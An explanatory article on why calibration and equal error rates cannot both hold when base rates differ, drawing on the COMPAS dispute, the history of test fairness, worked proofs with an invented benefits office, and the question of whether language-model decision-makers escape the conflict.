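# Why calibration and equal error rates conflict for any decision-maker, whether formula, person or language model

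## What do calibration and equal error rates each ask for?

Calibration and equal error rates are two statistical tests of whether predictions about people treat two groups alike. Such predictions include whether a defendant will be arrested again, whether a benefit claim contains an error, and whether an applicant will do a job well. Calibration requires that among people given the same predicted chance of an outcome, the outcome occurs equally often in both groups. Equal error rates require that among people with the same actual outcome, predictions are wrong equally often in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that no decision-maker can meet both requirements outside a few special cases. Both papers followed a public dispute over software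 used in American courts.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool, developed by the company Northpointe, that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing a new offence. In Broward County, Florida, judges saw the scores when they decided whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people with their arrest records over the next two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, 28.0% of Black defendants had received a low score, compared with 47.7% of white defendants. *Machine Bias* concluded that the software was biased against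 Black people.

Northpointe replied that these were the wrong rates to compare. It argued that what mattered was how often a higher-risk label proved correct, and that the label did about equally well in both groups. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 63% of Black defendants with medium or high scores had a new arrest, compared with 59% of white defendants with such scores. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, compares the groups within each risk category. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk, 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. Once their statistical model included the score, adding race did not significantly improve the prediction.

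Both sides had their arithmetic right. The counts that ProPublica published show how that is possible ("flagged" here means a medium or high score):

| Defendants | Flagged, new arrest | Flagged, no new arrest | Not flagged, new arrest | Not flagged, no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,369 | 805 | 532 | 990 |
| White | 505 | 349 | 461 | 1,139 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a flag, which is the 44.9% in the headline. Those 805 were also 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants with a flag. For white defendants, the 349 mistaken flags were 23.5% of the 1,488 with no new arrest and 41% of the 854 with a flag. So mistaken flags were nearly twice as common for Black defendants as for white defendants among people with no new arrest, but slightly less common among people with a flag. Both calculations count the same mistaken flags but divide them by different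 groups, and the make-up of those groups differs between Black and white defendants because 51% of the Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

Flores and colleagues also criticized the investigation for grouping medium scores with high ones. If only a high score counts as a flag, the share of defendants with no new arrest who are flagged falls to 14% for Black and 5% for white defendants, while the share of defendants with a new arrest who are not flagged rises to 62% and 80%. The rates change a great deal, but both gaps keep the same direction. A later re-analysis, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a more serious mistake in how the data were assembled, which had raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorts the share of flagged people who have a new arrest, but it hardly affects the headline error rates. Each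 of those is calculated only among people with a new arrest or only among people without one, and adding extra people to one group need not change the proportions within it.

### The terms

The *outcome* is the fact that a decision-maker tries to predict. A person is *positive* if the outcome is true of them and *negative* if it is not, so a defendant with a new arrest is positive even though the outcome is bad. The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members who are positive, so the base rates in Broward County were 51% and 39%. A *score* is a number from 0 to 1 given as the probability that the outcome is true of a person. A *flag* is a yes decision, meaning a prediction that the outcome is true of the person. Decision-makers often flag everyone whose score reaches some threshold.

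Once the outcomes are in, three rates describe how the flags performed:

- The *predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are positive.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of negative people whom the procedure flags.
- The *false negative rate* is the share of positive people whom it does not flag.

*Predictive parity*, the property Northpointe appealed to, means that the predictive value is equal across groups. *Error-rate balance* means that false positive rates and false negative rates are each equal across groups. For procedures that produce scores but no flags, Kleinberg and colleagues use the analogous condition that the average score of positive people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of negative people.

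*Calibration within groups* requires that, in each group, a share s of the people with score s be positive. If 100 people in one group and 1,000 in the other have a score of 0.3, about 30 of the first and 300 of the second should be positive. Chouldechova uses a slightly weaker version, in which the share of positive people at each score must be the same in both groups but need not equal the score. COMPAS scores can meet only the weaker version, because a 7 is a rank, not a 70% probability. But if each rank has the same rearrest rate in both groups, replacing the rank with that rate makes the score fully calibrated.

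Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), for instance, describes Northpointe's reply as an appeal to calibration, whereas Chouldechova attributes predictive parity to the company and calibration to Flores and colleagues. Calibrated scores can still lack predictive parity. Suppose a procedure flags everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.9, and most flagged people in one group have a 0.9 while most in the other have a 0.6. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the predictive value will be higher in the first group. If only one score is above the threshold, calibration guarantees predictive parity.

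### Whose complaint each criterion answers

Calibration helps people who must act on a score before they know the outcome, such as a judge or a claims official. If 0.8 meant an 80% chance in one group and a 60% chance in the other, an official who wanted to be accurate would have to look up the claimant's group before interpreting the score. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that without calibration, the decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

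Error-rate balance addresses the concern of people who are wrongly flagged. A claimant who knows their claim is correct will find little comfort in hearing that four in five people with the same flag did have an error. They want to know how often the office flags people with correct claims, and whether it does so more often in one group. If it does, the honest claimants in that group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe of the same situation. Demirchyan (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness*, traces the force of ProPublica's finding to a similar thought, that it is especially odious to punish people for something they did not do. When a flag brings help, as when a medical test decides who gets treatment, the false negative rate matters most because the person with a grievance is the one the test misses.

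The official asks how likely the outcome is given a person's score, while the claimant asks how likely a particular score is given the person's actual outcome. Whether fairness requires satisfying both is a separate question.

### A benefits office with two groups of claimants

In an invented example, a benefits office reviews 1,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B. Claims that contain an error count as positives, and they make up 50% of A's claims and 32% of B's. Each claim gets a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and the office flags those that score 0.8.

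| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |
| Score 0.8, flagged | 500 claims, 400 with errors | 200 claims, 160 with errors |
| Score 0.2, not flagged | 500 claims, 100 with errors | 800 claims, 160 with errors |
| Share with errors at score 0.8 | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Share with errors at score 0.2 | 100/500 = 20% | 160/800 = 20% |
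| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 5.9% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |

The scores are exactly calibrated in both groups. Four in five claims with a score of 0.8 contain an error, whichever group the claimant belongs to. Since 0.8 is the only score above the threshold, the predictive value is also 80% in both groups, which meets Northpointe's standard.

Claimants face different error rates in the two groups. The office flags 100 of the 500 correct claims in group A, or one in five, and 40 of the 680 correct claims in group B, or one in seventeen. A person in A who has filled in every form properly is therefore more than three times as likely to be flagged as an equally careful person in B. Among claims with errors, the office misses one in five in A and one in two in B. The average scores are also higher in A, at 0.32 against about 0.24 for correct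 claims and 0.68 against 0.50 for claims with errors.

The example holds however the office arrived at its scores, because both criteria are *outcome-level*, meaning an auditor can compute them from a list of each claimant's group, the decision and the outcome. A *process-level* criterion concerns how a decision is made. One such test takes a claim from A, changes only the stated group to B, and checks whether the answer changes. A procedure can pass that test and still have very unequal error rates. For example, the office might ignore group and score claims on late paperwork alone, but late paperwork might go with errors and be more common in A. COMPAS was somewhat like this. Angwin and colleagues reported that its scores came from 137 questions, none of them about race, but its co-creator Tim Brennan told them it is hard to build such a score without items that correlate with race, such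 as poverty and joblessness. The reverse can also happen, when an official treats the groups differently but ends up with equal error rates, by luck or design.

### The same conflict in educational and employment testing

The 2016 dispute repeated one that testing specialists had half a century earlier. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in American employment and in federally funded education, researchers began trying to define numerically what makes an entrance or hiring test unfair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the definitions that followed. T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, held that a test is biased if a single prediction line, fitted to everyone, consistently predicts too high or too low for one group. Her definition is close to calibration, and the professional standards that Flores and colleagues cited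 against ProPublica belong to the same tradition.

Others thought Cleary's test was incomplete when base rates differ. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. (For flags in the benefits office, this ratio is 500/500 in A and 200/320 in B, so the office fails.) In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, which amounts to equal false negative rates. In the same year Robert Linn described what is now called predictive parity, without recommending it, and by 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had fully stated error-rate balance. People in the field recognized the disagreement early. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973), a memorandum for the Educational Testing Service, already set out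 four models of fair selection in non-technical language.

Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that some of these definitions exclude one another. He restated each definition as a required correlation between test score and group membership. Suppose that group and later performance have a correlation of 0.2, and test score and later performance a correlation of 0.5. Cleary's definition requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and score (0.2 divided by 0.5), and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third definition, closely related to error-rate balance, holds that group should make no difference to the score once performance is known. It requires a correlation of 0.1 (0.2 times 0.5). The three required correlations are equal only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if performance is uncorrelated with group. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that work on such definitions nearly stopped after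 1976. In 2001, Cole judged that about thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

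## Why can both not hold when base rates differ?

Calibration and equal error rates are compatible only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, much the same two exceptions that Darlington found. Kleinberg and colleagues proved this for scores. Their full proof uses matrices, but the argument can be made with averages alone.

### The proof for scores

If the scores in a group are calibrated, their average equals the group's base rate. Calibration means that a share s of the people with score s are positive, so their scores add up to the number of positives among them. For example, the 200 claims in B that score 0.8 have scores adding up to 160, and 160 of them contain an error. This holds at every score, so all the scores in the group add up to its number of positives. Dividing both totals by the size of the group gives the average score and the base rate, so these are equal too.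 In the benefits office, both are 0.5 in A and 0.32 in B.

Now split that average by outcome. Let x be the average score of negative people and y the average score of positive people. If the base rate is p, negative people make up 1 − p of the group, so

p = (1 − p)x + py

For A this reads 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.68, and for B it reads 0.32 = 0.68 × 0.235 + 0.32 × 0.5. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because x and y differ between the groups. Error-rate balance, in its version for scores, requires them to be the same. If the two base rates are p and q, a single pair x and y must then satisfy both

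p = (1 − p)x + py

q = (1 − q)x + qy

and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

p − q = (p − q)(y − x)

When the base rates differ, dividing by p − q gives y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so two averages can be a full point apart only if x = 0 and y = 1. Every negative person must then have a score of exactly 0 and every positive person a score of exactly 1, which is perfect prediction.

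The office could enforce balance by giving B's claims the same average scores as A's, 0.32 for correct claims and 0.68 for claims with errors. The average score in B would then be 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 0.68, or about 0.435, which implies about 435 errors in a group that has 320.

Rearranging the first equation as (1 − p)x = p(1 − y) helps show why this happens. The left side is the score that goes to negative people, who ideally would have none, and the right side is the amount by which positive people fall short of 1. Calibration makes this surplus and shortfall equal, and both happen to be 160 points per 1,000 claims in each of the office's groups. In A, the surplus is spread over 500 correct claims and the shortfall over 500 claims with errors. B has 680 correct claims and only 320 with errors, so the surplus per correct claim is smaller and the shortfall per claim with errors is larger.

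The conflict has two exceptions. The first is equal base rates, which make p − q zero, so the subtraction no longer constrains x and y. A score that meets both criteria then always exists, because the office could give everybody the base rate, although that score would be useless for telling claims apart. Equal base rates don't guarantee balance, however. If half the claims in each group contained errors but the paperwork was clearer in one group, calibrated scores there might average 0.1 for correct claims and 0.9 for claims with errors, compared with 0.32 and 0.68 in the other group. The arithmetic would not force that gap. The second exception is perfect prediction, which Kleinberg and colleagues define as having enough information on file to settle the outcome for every person.

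The theorem holds even if the decision procedure has the exact probability of the outcome for each combination of facts on file and can randomize and use group membership. Better statistics would therefore not remove the conflict. A different method would not remove it either, because the proof depends only on the final scores. Relaxing the criteria slightly does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the theorem.

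The proof uses calibration only to establish that each group's average score equals its base rate, and even this condition is stronger than necessary. Smola and Smola show that the conflict remains if the average score misses the base rate by the same amount in both groups, so adding five points to everyone's score would not remove it. The proof does require a yes-or-no outcome. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an example with a numerical outcome in which imperfect predictions meet both criteria even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

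### The same conflict for yes/no decisions

Chouldechova proved a version for flags. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR for the false positive rate, FNR for the false negative rate and PPV for the predictive value. The group has pN positive people, of whom the procedure flags a share 1 − FNR, which makes p(1 − FNR)N correct flags. It has (1 − p)N negative people, which makes (1 − p) × FPR × N mistaken flags. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there must be (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken flags for every correct one. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two counts and solving for the false positive rate gives

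FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and in B it is 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9%, as in the original table. The identity follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any set of flags that includes at least one correct one.

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds that a member of the group is positive, which the office cannot control. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the other factors are equal, so the false positive rates must be proportional to the odds. In the office, A's false positive rate would have to be about 2.1 times B's. In Broward County, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. A tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as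 for white defendants.

If the office set B's error rates equal to A's, at 20% for both false negatives and false positives, it would catch 256 of B's 320 errors and flag 136 of B's 680 correct claims. The table compares this with another option, in which B keeps the same predictive value as A and gets A's false negative rate.

| | A | B at present | B with A's error rates | B with A's predictive value and false negative rate |
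|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 500 | 200 | 392 | 320 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 | 256 | 256 |
| Mistaken flags | 100 | 40 | 136 | 64 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% | 20% | 9.4% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% | 65.3% | 80% |
| Errors among unflagged claims | 20% | 20% | 10.5% | 9.4% |

With equal error rates, B's predictive value falls to 65.3%, so more than a third of the flags in B are mistaken, compared with a fifth in A. Unflagged claims also differ, with errors in 10.5% of those in B and 20% of those in A.

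The last two columns show better results than the office could achieve now, because both require better evidence about B's claims than its present scores contain. With those scores, the office would have to flag 62% of B's correct claims to catch 80% of B's errors. Even with the better evidence, the predictive value falls to 65.3%.

This version of the conflict has an escape that the version for scores lacks. If a flag is never wrong when raised, the predictive value is 100% and the false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate. The false negative rates are then free to match. Suppose the office flags only claims that duplicate an earlier payment, and that these make up 40% of the errors in each group. It flags 200 claims in A and 128 in B, all correctly, and misses 60% of the errors in both. Predictive parity and error-rate balance both hold, with different base rates and a procedure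 that is far from perfect. (Smola and Smola note one further exception, a procedure whose flags are never right.)

The office has made a flag mean the same thing in both groups, but among unflagged claims, 37.5% contain an error in A and 22% in B. A calibrated score would have to reflect this difference, so correct claims would average 0.375 in A and 0.22 in B, and calibration and balance would conflict again. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also applies to yes/no decisions, but there it requires both "flagged" and "not flagged" to mean the same in each group. Chouldechova requires this only of "flagged".

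### Calibrated scores and equal error rates in the flags

Each theorem concerns two properties of a single output, the scores in one case and the flags in the other. Many offices produce both, and calibrated scores do not guarantee that the flags have predictive parity. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that even flags based on true probabilities can lack it. Could the scores then be calibrated while the flags have equal error rates?

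Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) proved in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that this is often possible. The benefits office could apply their method to its present scores. In A, it would flag a random 68% of the claims that score 0.8. In B, it would flag all the claims that score 0.8 and a random 8% of those that score 0.2. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 13.5% and a false negative rate of 46%.

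The office then discards the old scores and gives each claim a new one, equal to the share of errors among claims from the same group that received the same decision. In A the new scores are 0.80 for flagged claims and 0.35 for the rest, and in B they are 0.65 and 0.20. These scores are calibrated by construction. An official who receives them and flags everything above 0.5 will reproduce the same flags without looking at anyone's group. The office set different cut-offs for the two groups when it used the old scores, but the official needs only one cut-off for the new scores.

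This result is consistent with both theorems. The predictive values are 80% in A and 65% in B, as Chouldechova's identity requires. Claims with errors have an average score of 0.59 in A and 0.44 in B, so the scores are still unbalanced. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a blog post, makes the same point with base rates of 80% and 20%. Its calibrated scores produce flags with equal error rates, but the flags are correct 95% of the time in one group and 56% in the other.

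The office's new rule is less accurate. The original rule made 400 mistakes across the 2,000 claims, and the new one makes about 536, which is the fewest possible with equal error rates and the evidence the office has. The office also now chooses at random between some claimants whose files look equally suspicious.

Reich and Vijaykumar show that the method works only if, in each group, the share of positives is at or above the cut-off among flagged people and below it among everyone else. If the office wanted to flag only claims with at least a 70% chance of error, it would have to flag none to meet this condition, because with equal error rates and the present evidence, the predictive value in B never rises above 65.3%. More informative data widen the range of workable cut-offs.

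When Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to the Broward County scores with a cut-off of 0.54, the gaps in error rates disappeared and the scores remained calibrated. They also tried it on survey data about who could keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments, imagining a lender that approves only applicants very likely to pay. Using the most accurate scores, the lender approved 79.5% of the reliable payers with higher education and 66.1% of those with at most a secondary education. Using the new scores, it approved 72.7% of both groups, and its loss, on the paper's scale, rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Equalizing those approval rates without calibration produced exactly the same loss, so keeping the scores calibrated did not increase the loss in this case, although Reich and Vijaykumar had let the false positive rates differ.

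### Equalizing one kind of error

An office might care about the scores themselves but be content to equalize only one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out when it can do this with calibrated scores. They plot each group as a point, with x, the average score of negative people, on the horizontal axis and 1 − y, the average shortfall of positive people, on the vertical axis. For a group with base rate p, calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p. The origin is perfect prediction. At the far end of the line, everyone in the group gets the base rate as their score, so the office can't use the scores to tell them apart.

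A's line has a slope of 1 and B's a slope of 2.1, so they meet only at the origin, which shows the impossibility theorem graphically. But points on the two lines can share a horizontal or a vertical position, so calibration is compatible with equal average scores among negatives or among positives. It is also compatible with an equal weighted sum of the two errors.

Since the office cannot improve the scores of the group with the larger error, it has to worsen those of the other group. Pleiss and colleagues do this by choosing some members of the other group at random and replacing their scores with that group's base rate. A random sample has, on average, the same share of positives as the whole group, so the scores stay calibrated. To equalize the sum of the two errors, the office would have to give a random 26% of A's claims a score of 0.5. To equalize the average score of correct claims,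 it would have to give every claim in B the same score, 0.32, and discard all it knew about them. That average is 0.32 in A and 0.235 in B, and the highest value that calibration allows in B is B's base rate, which is also 0.32.

Pleiss and colleagues dislike their own solution because it achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, and the people affected are chosen at random. They also prove that no other calibrated method can achieve the same equality with a lower error rate. Adding a second, different constraint of the same kind brings back the full impossibility. Each constraint fixes the office's position on B's line for a given position on A's line, and two different constraints agree only at the origin.

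Results on real data were mixed. In heart disease predictions, equalizing a weighted sum of errors between middle-aged and older adults made predictions only slightly worse. When Pleiss and colleagues equalized false negatives between men and women in income predictions, the gap in false positives grew. For COMPAS, they found that even false positives alone could not be equalized while keeping scores calibrated. Black defendants with no new arrest had a higher average score than any calibrated score could give white defendants with no new arrest, unless it predicted worse than giving every white defendant the base rate for white defendants.

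This result is compatible with Reich and Vijaykumar's success with COMPAS because the two papers equalized different things. Pleiss and colleagues tried to match the average scores of people in the negative class across groups, while Reich and Vijaykumar matched the share of those people who were flagged. Matching the share flagged leaves much more freedom to adjust scores, because a score can change a lot without crossing a cut-off.

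### Other measures of fairness

The conflict also extends to a third kind of measure. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, sorted the common measures for yes/no decisions into three families. The first contains the false positive and false negative rates. The second contains the predictive value and the share of positives among unflagged people. The third contains only the number of flags divided by the number of positives, which is Thorndike's 1971 criterion. If base rates differ and a procedure makes both kinds of mistake, equalizing every measure in one family across groups forces at least one measure in each of the other two to differ.

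The link between error rates and Thorndike's ratio shows how the proof works. Flags are either correct or mistaken, so

flags / positives = (1 − FNR) + FPR × (1 − p)/p

When error rates are equal, the only term on the right-hand side that differs between groups is (1 − p)/p, which falls as the base rate rises. If B had A's error rates, there would be 1.225 flags per error in B and exactly one in A. Miconi also calculated the ratio for COMPAS, which flagged 58.8% of Black defendants, more than had a new arrest, and 34.8% of white defendants, fewer than had one. The tool was harsher on Black defendants by this measure too, and ProPublica's critics could not have rebutted this by citing predictive values, because equal positive and negative predictive values make such a gap unavoidable.

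Miconi's result concerns whole families of measures, but individual measures from different families can still be equal across groups. In the last column of the table above, B matches A on predictive value, the false negative rate and flags per error, which is one measure from each family. The false positive rate and the share of errors among unflagged claims still differ. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie examined seven common criteria and found 12 combinations that a procedure can satisfy together and to which none of the other criteria can be added.

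Equal flag rates also conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ. The share of a group that the office flags is FPR + p(1 − FNR − FPR). If two groups have the same error rates but different values of p, their shares can be equal only if 1 − FNR equals FPR. Claims with errors and correct claims are then equally likely to be flagged, so the flags carry no information about the outcome. Calibration conflicts with equal average scores because it requires each group's average score to equal its base rate. Smola and Smola combine these results with the original one to show that, when base rates differ, no informative score except a perfect one satisfies any two of calibration, equal error rates at every threshold, and an equal distribution of scores.

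Smola and Smola's main theorem shows that a procedure can pass every criterion on an auditor's finite list and still fail a new one, even when base rates are equal. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share flagged or the average number of late forms. They represent the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A procedure passes a criterion when the arrow is at right angles to the criterion's direction. A finite list covers only finitely many directions, so the arrow can be at right angles to all of them and still have some length. The auditor can then add a criterion that points along the arrow, and the procedure will fail it.

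Under this result, passing a list of criteria is not enough, whereas the theorems of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Chouldechova show that certain lists are impossible to pass. Smola and Smola state most of the result's limits. If the data can take only a few values, a finite list can settle whether the groups are alike. The framework does not cover tests that compare individuals or trace causes. The criterion that the procedure fails also need not matter to anyone. For example, two groups of claims might match on every average the auditor checked and differ only in how much their cover letters vary in length. That difference would be a violation under the theorem, but whether it is unfair to a claimant depends on what the office does with cover letters.

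## Does it matter who or what decides?

None of these proofs depends on how the office arrives at its scores. They could come from a formula, from an experienced official, or from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which can read a claimant's whole file and write a judgment about it. The argument that the conflict affects all of them has four steps:

1. Once a decision procedure has dealt with a set of people and their outcomes are in, an auditor can draw up a table with one row per person, giving the person's group, the score or decision, and the outcome.
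2. The auditor can check calibration and error-rate balance from this table alone.
3. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no table satisfies both criteria. This is arithmetic.
4. Every procedure leaves a table of this kind, so under those conditions no procedure satisfies both criteria.

Training, reasoning and intentions all influence the entries in the table, but the arithmetic uses only the entries, so they cannot make the third step false. Only the first step concerns the procedure, and it requires only that each person has an answer and an outcome. (Tasks with no outcome, or a disputed one, fall outside the argument.)

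*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such outcome-level criteria "oblivious". For yes/no decisions about two groups, the table reduces to eight counts: the numbers of flagged and unflagged people with and without the outcome in each group. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) wrote most of the common group criteria as simple functions of these counts in *FACT*, so they could look for the best compromises by varying the counts, without reference to any particular predictor.

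In the benefits office, A has 500 claims with errors and 500 correct ones, and B has 320 and 680, whoever reviews them. The reviewer controls only how many claims to flag in each of these four sets. Equal error rates require B to have 0.64 times as many correct flags as A (320/500) and 1.36 times as many mistaken ones (680/500), so the ratio of correct to mistaken flags in B is less than half the ratio in A. A reviewer who flagged more or fewer claims would still need the same two multipliers to equalize the error rates.

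Kleinberg and colleagues state that their theorem holds for any method of producing scores, "algorithmic or otherwise", and Miconi states that his also covers human predictions. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a review by one of Kleinberg's co-authors, attributes the problem to predicting risk, with or without an algorithm. A language model's judgment does differ from a formula's in several ways that might seem to matter.

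### What the decision-maker knows

A language model can use information that a formula cannot. The formula might take a dozen entries from the claim form, while the model also reads the claimant's letter, which mentions a lodger. In Kleinberg and colleagues' framework, however, a person's file is a *feature vector*, a list of everything the procedure can observe. The list can be of any length and contain anything, so adding the letter only makes it longer.

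Suppose the letters were informative enough for the office to replace its scores of 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.95 and 0.05 and remain perfectly calibrated. It would flag 500 claims in A and 300 in B, and its mistakes would fall from 400 to 100. But it would still flag 5% of the correct claims in A and 2.2% in B, and miss 5% of the errors in A and 10.9% in B. These error rates would still differ between A and B because the base rates differ and some predictions are still wrong.

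A model can also decide different cases for different reasons. It might flag one claim for an inconsistent date and pass another with the same fault because the letter explains it. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this, since they treat a procedure as an arbitrary function from files to scores. The function need not follow a general rule and could be a list of separate judgments, one for each file.

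The auditor's table does not record the reasons for a decision. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, give an example in which a language model twice assessed a defendant with 11 prior charges and both times concluded "high risk". Its written reasoning relied on the criminal record and the current charge in one assessment, and also cited the defendant's race in the other. A process-level criterion would treat the two assessments very differently, but their entries in the table are identical.

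The theorem also covers a decision-maker who knows the person's group, although this seems a more serious challenge to it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the procedure uses the file but not the group, and that people with the same file have the same chance of being positive whichever group they belong to. An official who knows the group, and knows that late paperwork is a worse sign in A than in B, seems to break both assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues handle this case by splitting each feature vector in two. "Late paperwork" becomes "late paperwork, group A" and "late paperwork, group B", each with its own share of positives. The file now includes the group, so no file occurs in both groups and both assumptions hold.

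A language model may be able to infer a person's group even if nobody supplies it. Hardt and colleagues point out that omitting a protected attribute such as race is ineffective when other facts predict it, and Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, note that the group is easy to infer from the text in collections of biographies and online comments. Hardt and colleagues use group membership to set separate, partly random cut-offs that equalize error rates, as the benefits office did earlier. The office can then choose between calibration and equal error rates, but it still cannot achieve both.

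### Random answers and verbal verdicts

A language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Small changes to the prompt, the text given to the model, can also change the answer. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) cites an experiment in which changing only the formatting shifted accuracy on a classification task by up to 76 percentage points. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) found that models gave inconsistent answers to questions with the same meaning when the phrasing differed or when the questions came from different groups of users.

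Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers random choice, because it allows a procedure to give people with identical files different scores. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) likewise defines calibration as an average over both the people and the procedure's random choices. Averaging over many runs does not help the office, since each group's numbers of correct claims and claims with errors stay the same from run to run, and the average counts of flags follow the same arithmetic as the counts from one run. The table from any single run also cannot meet both criteria unless that run gets every claim right or every claim wrong.

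If claimants in A and B describe the same facts in different styles and a language model reacts to the style, it may create a gap beyond the one the arithmetic requires. *Prompt Fairness* recommends taking a majority vote over several answers, which made responses more stable and reduced differences between groups. Voting can remove some avoidable bias, but the votes still produce a table of decisions and outcomes, so the gap required by the arithmetic remains.

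A model, like an official, may write "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns" instead of giving a score. Kleinberg and colleagues deal with yes/no decisions by giving each answer a score equal to the share of positives among the people who receive it. An auditor can do the same with any set of phrases. Reich and Vijaykumar also prove a general version of the impossibility in which the output need not be a number.

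Giving verdicts in words does not remove the conflict. Error-rate balance requires the model to give each verdict to the same share of claims with errors in both groups, and to the same share of correct claims in both groups. Suppose "serious concerns" is four times as common among claims with errors as among correct ones. The odds that a claim with this verdict contains an error are then the group's base-rate odds multiplied by four. In A that gives 1 × 4, a probability of 80%, and in B it gives 0.47 × 4, a probability of 65%. An official who reads the phrase should therefore draw a different conclusion in each group, even though the model has applied it in the same way in both. A verdict avoids this problem only if the model gives it solely to claims with errors or solely to correct claims, and the conflict disappears only if every verdict is like that.

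Researchers can often obtain a number anyway. Xian and colleagues read the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. If a company does not release these, they suggest sampling many answers or asking the model to state a probability. A model could also use Reich and Vijaykumar's method to give calibrated scores and separate recommendations with equal error rates, but the recommendations would still have unequal predictive values.

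### Refusing to answer

The model could instead decline some cases and pass them to an official. Canetti and colleagues proved that these cases can be chosen so that the remaining decisions have equal error rates and a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, as is a decision not to flag. One of their methods passes people on at random, with chances that depend on their score and group, so that the remaining scores have the same distribution in both groups. The benefits office could do this by passing on 300 of the claims in A that score 0.8 and 300 of the claims in B that score 0.2.

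| | A, decided | B, decided | A, passed on | B, passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 700 | 700 | 300 | 300 |
| Claims with errors | 260 | 260 | 240 | 60 |
| Base rate | 37% | 37% | 80% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 160/200 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | | |
| Errors among unflagged claims | 100/500 = 20% | 100/500 = 20% | | |
| False positive rate | 40/440 = 9.1% | 40/440 = 9.1% | | |
| False negative rate | 100/260 = 38.5% | 100/260 = 38.5% | | |

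Every measure matches among the decided claims because their base rates are now equal. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* gives this explanation and adds that the theorem still applies to the whole process, including the person who receives the remaining cases. That person faces a harder version of the problem, with base rates of 80% and 20% instead of 50% and 32%.

Canetti and colleagues observe that equalizing all the measures while passing few people on to a second procedure seems to require passing on some cases in which confidence is fairly high, not only the doubtful ones. Using the Broward County data, they tried passing on only white defendants, only Black defendants, and an equal share of each. All three arrangements equalize the measures among the people who remain, but different people bear the burden of the second procedure.

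If nobody decides the refused cases, a refusal is a third verdict, and the argument about verbal verdicts applies to it. In the example, the model would refuse to decide 12% of the correct claims in A and 35% of those in B. A refusal would also mean an 80% chance of an error in A and a 20% chance in B.

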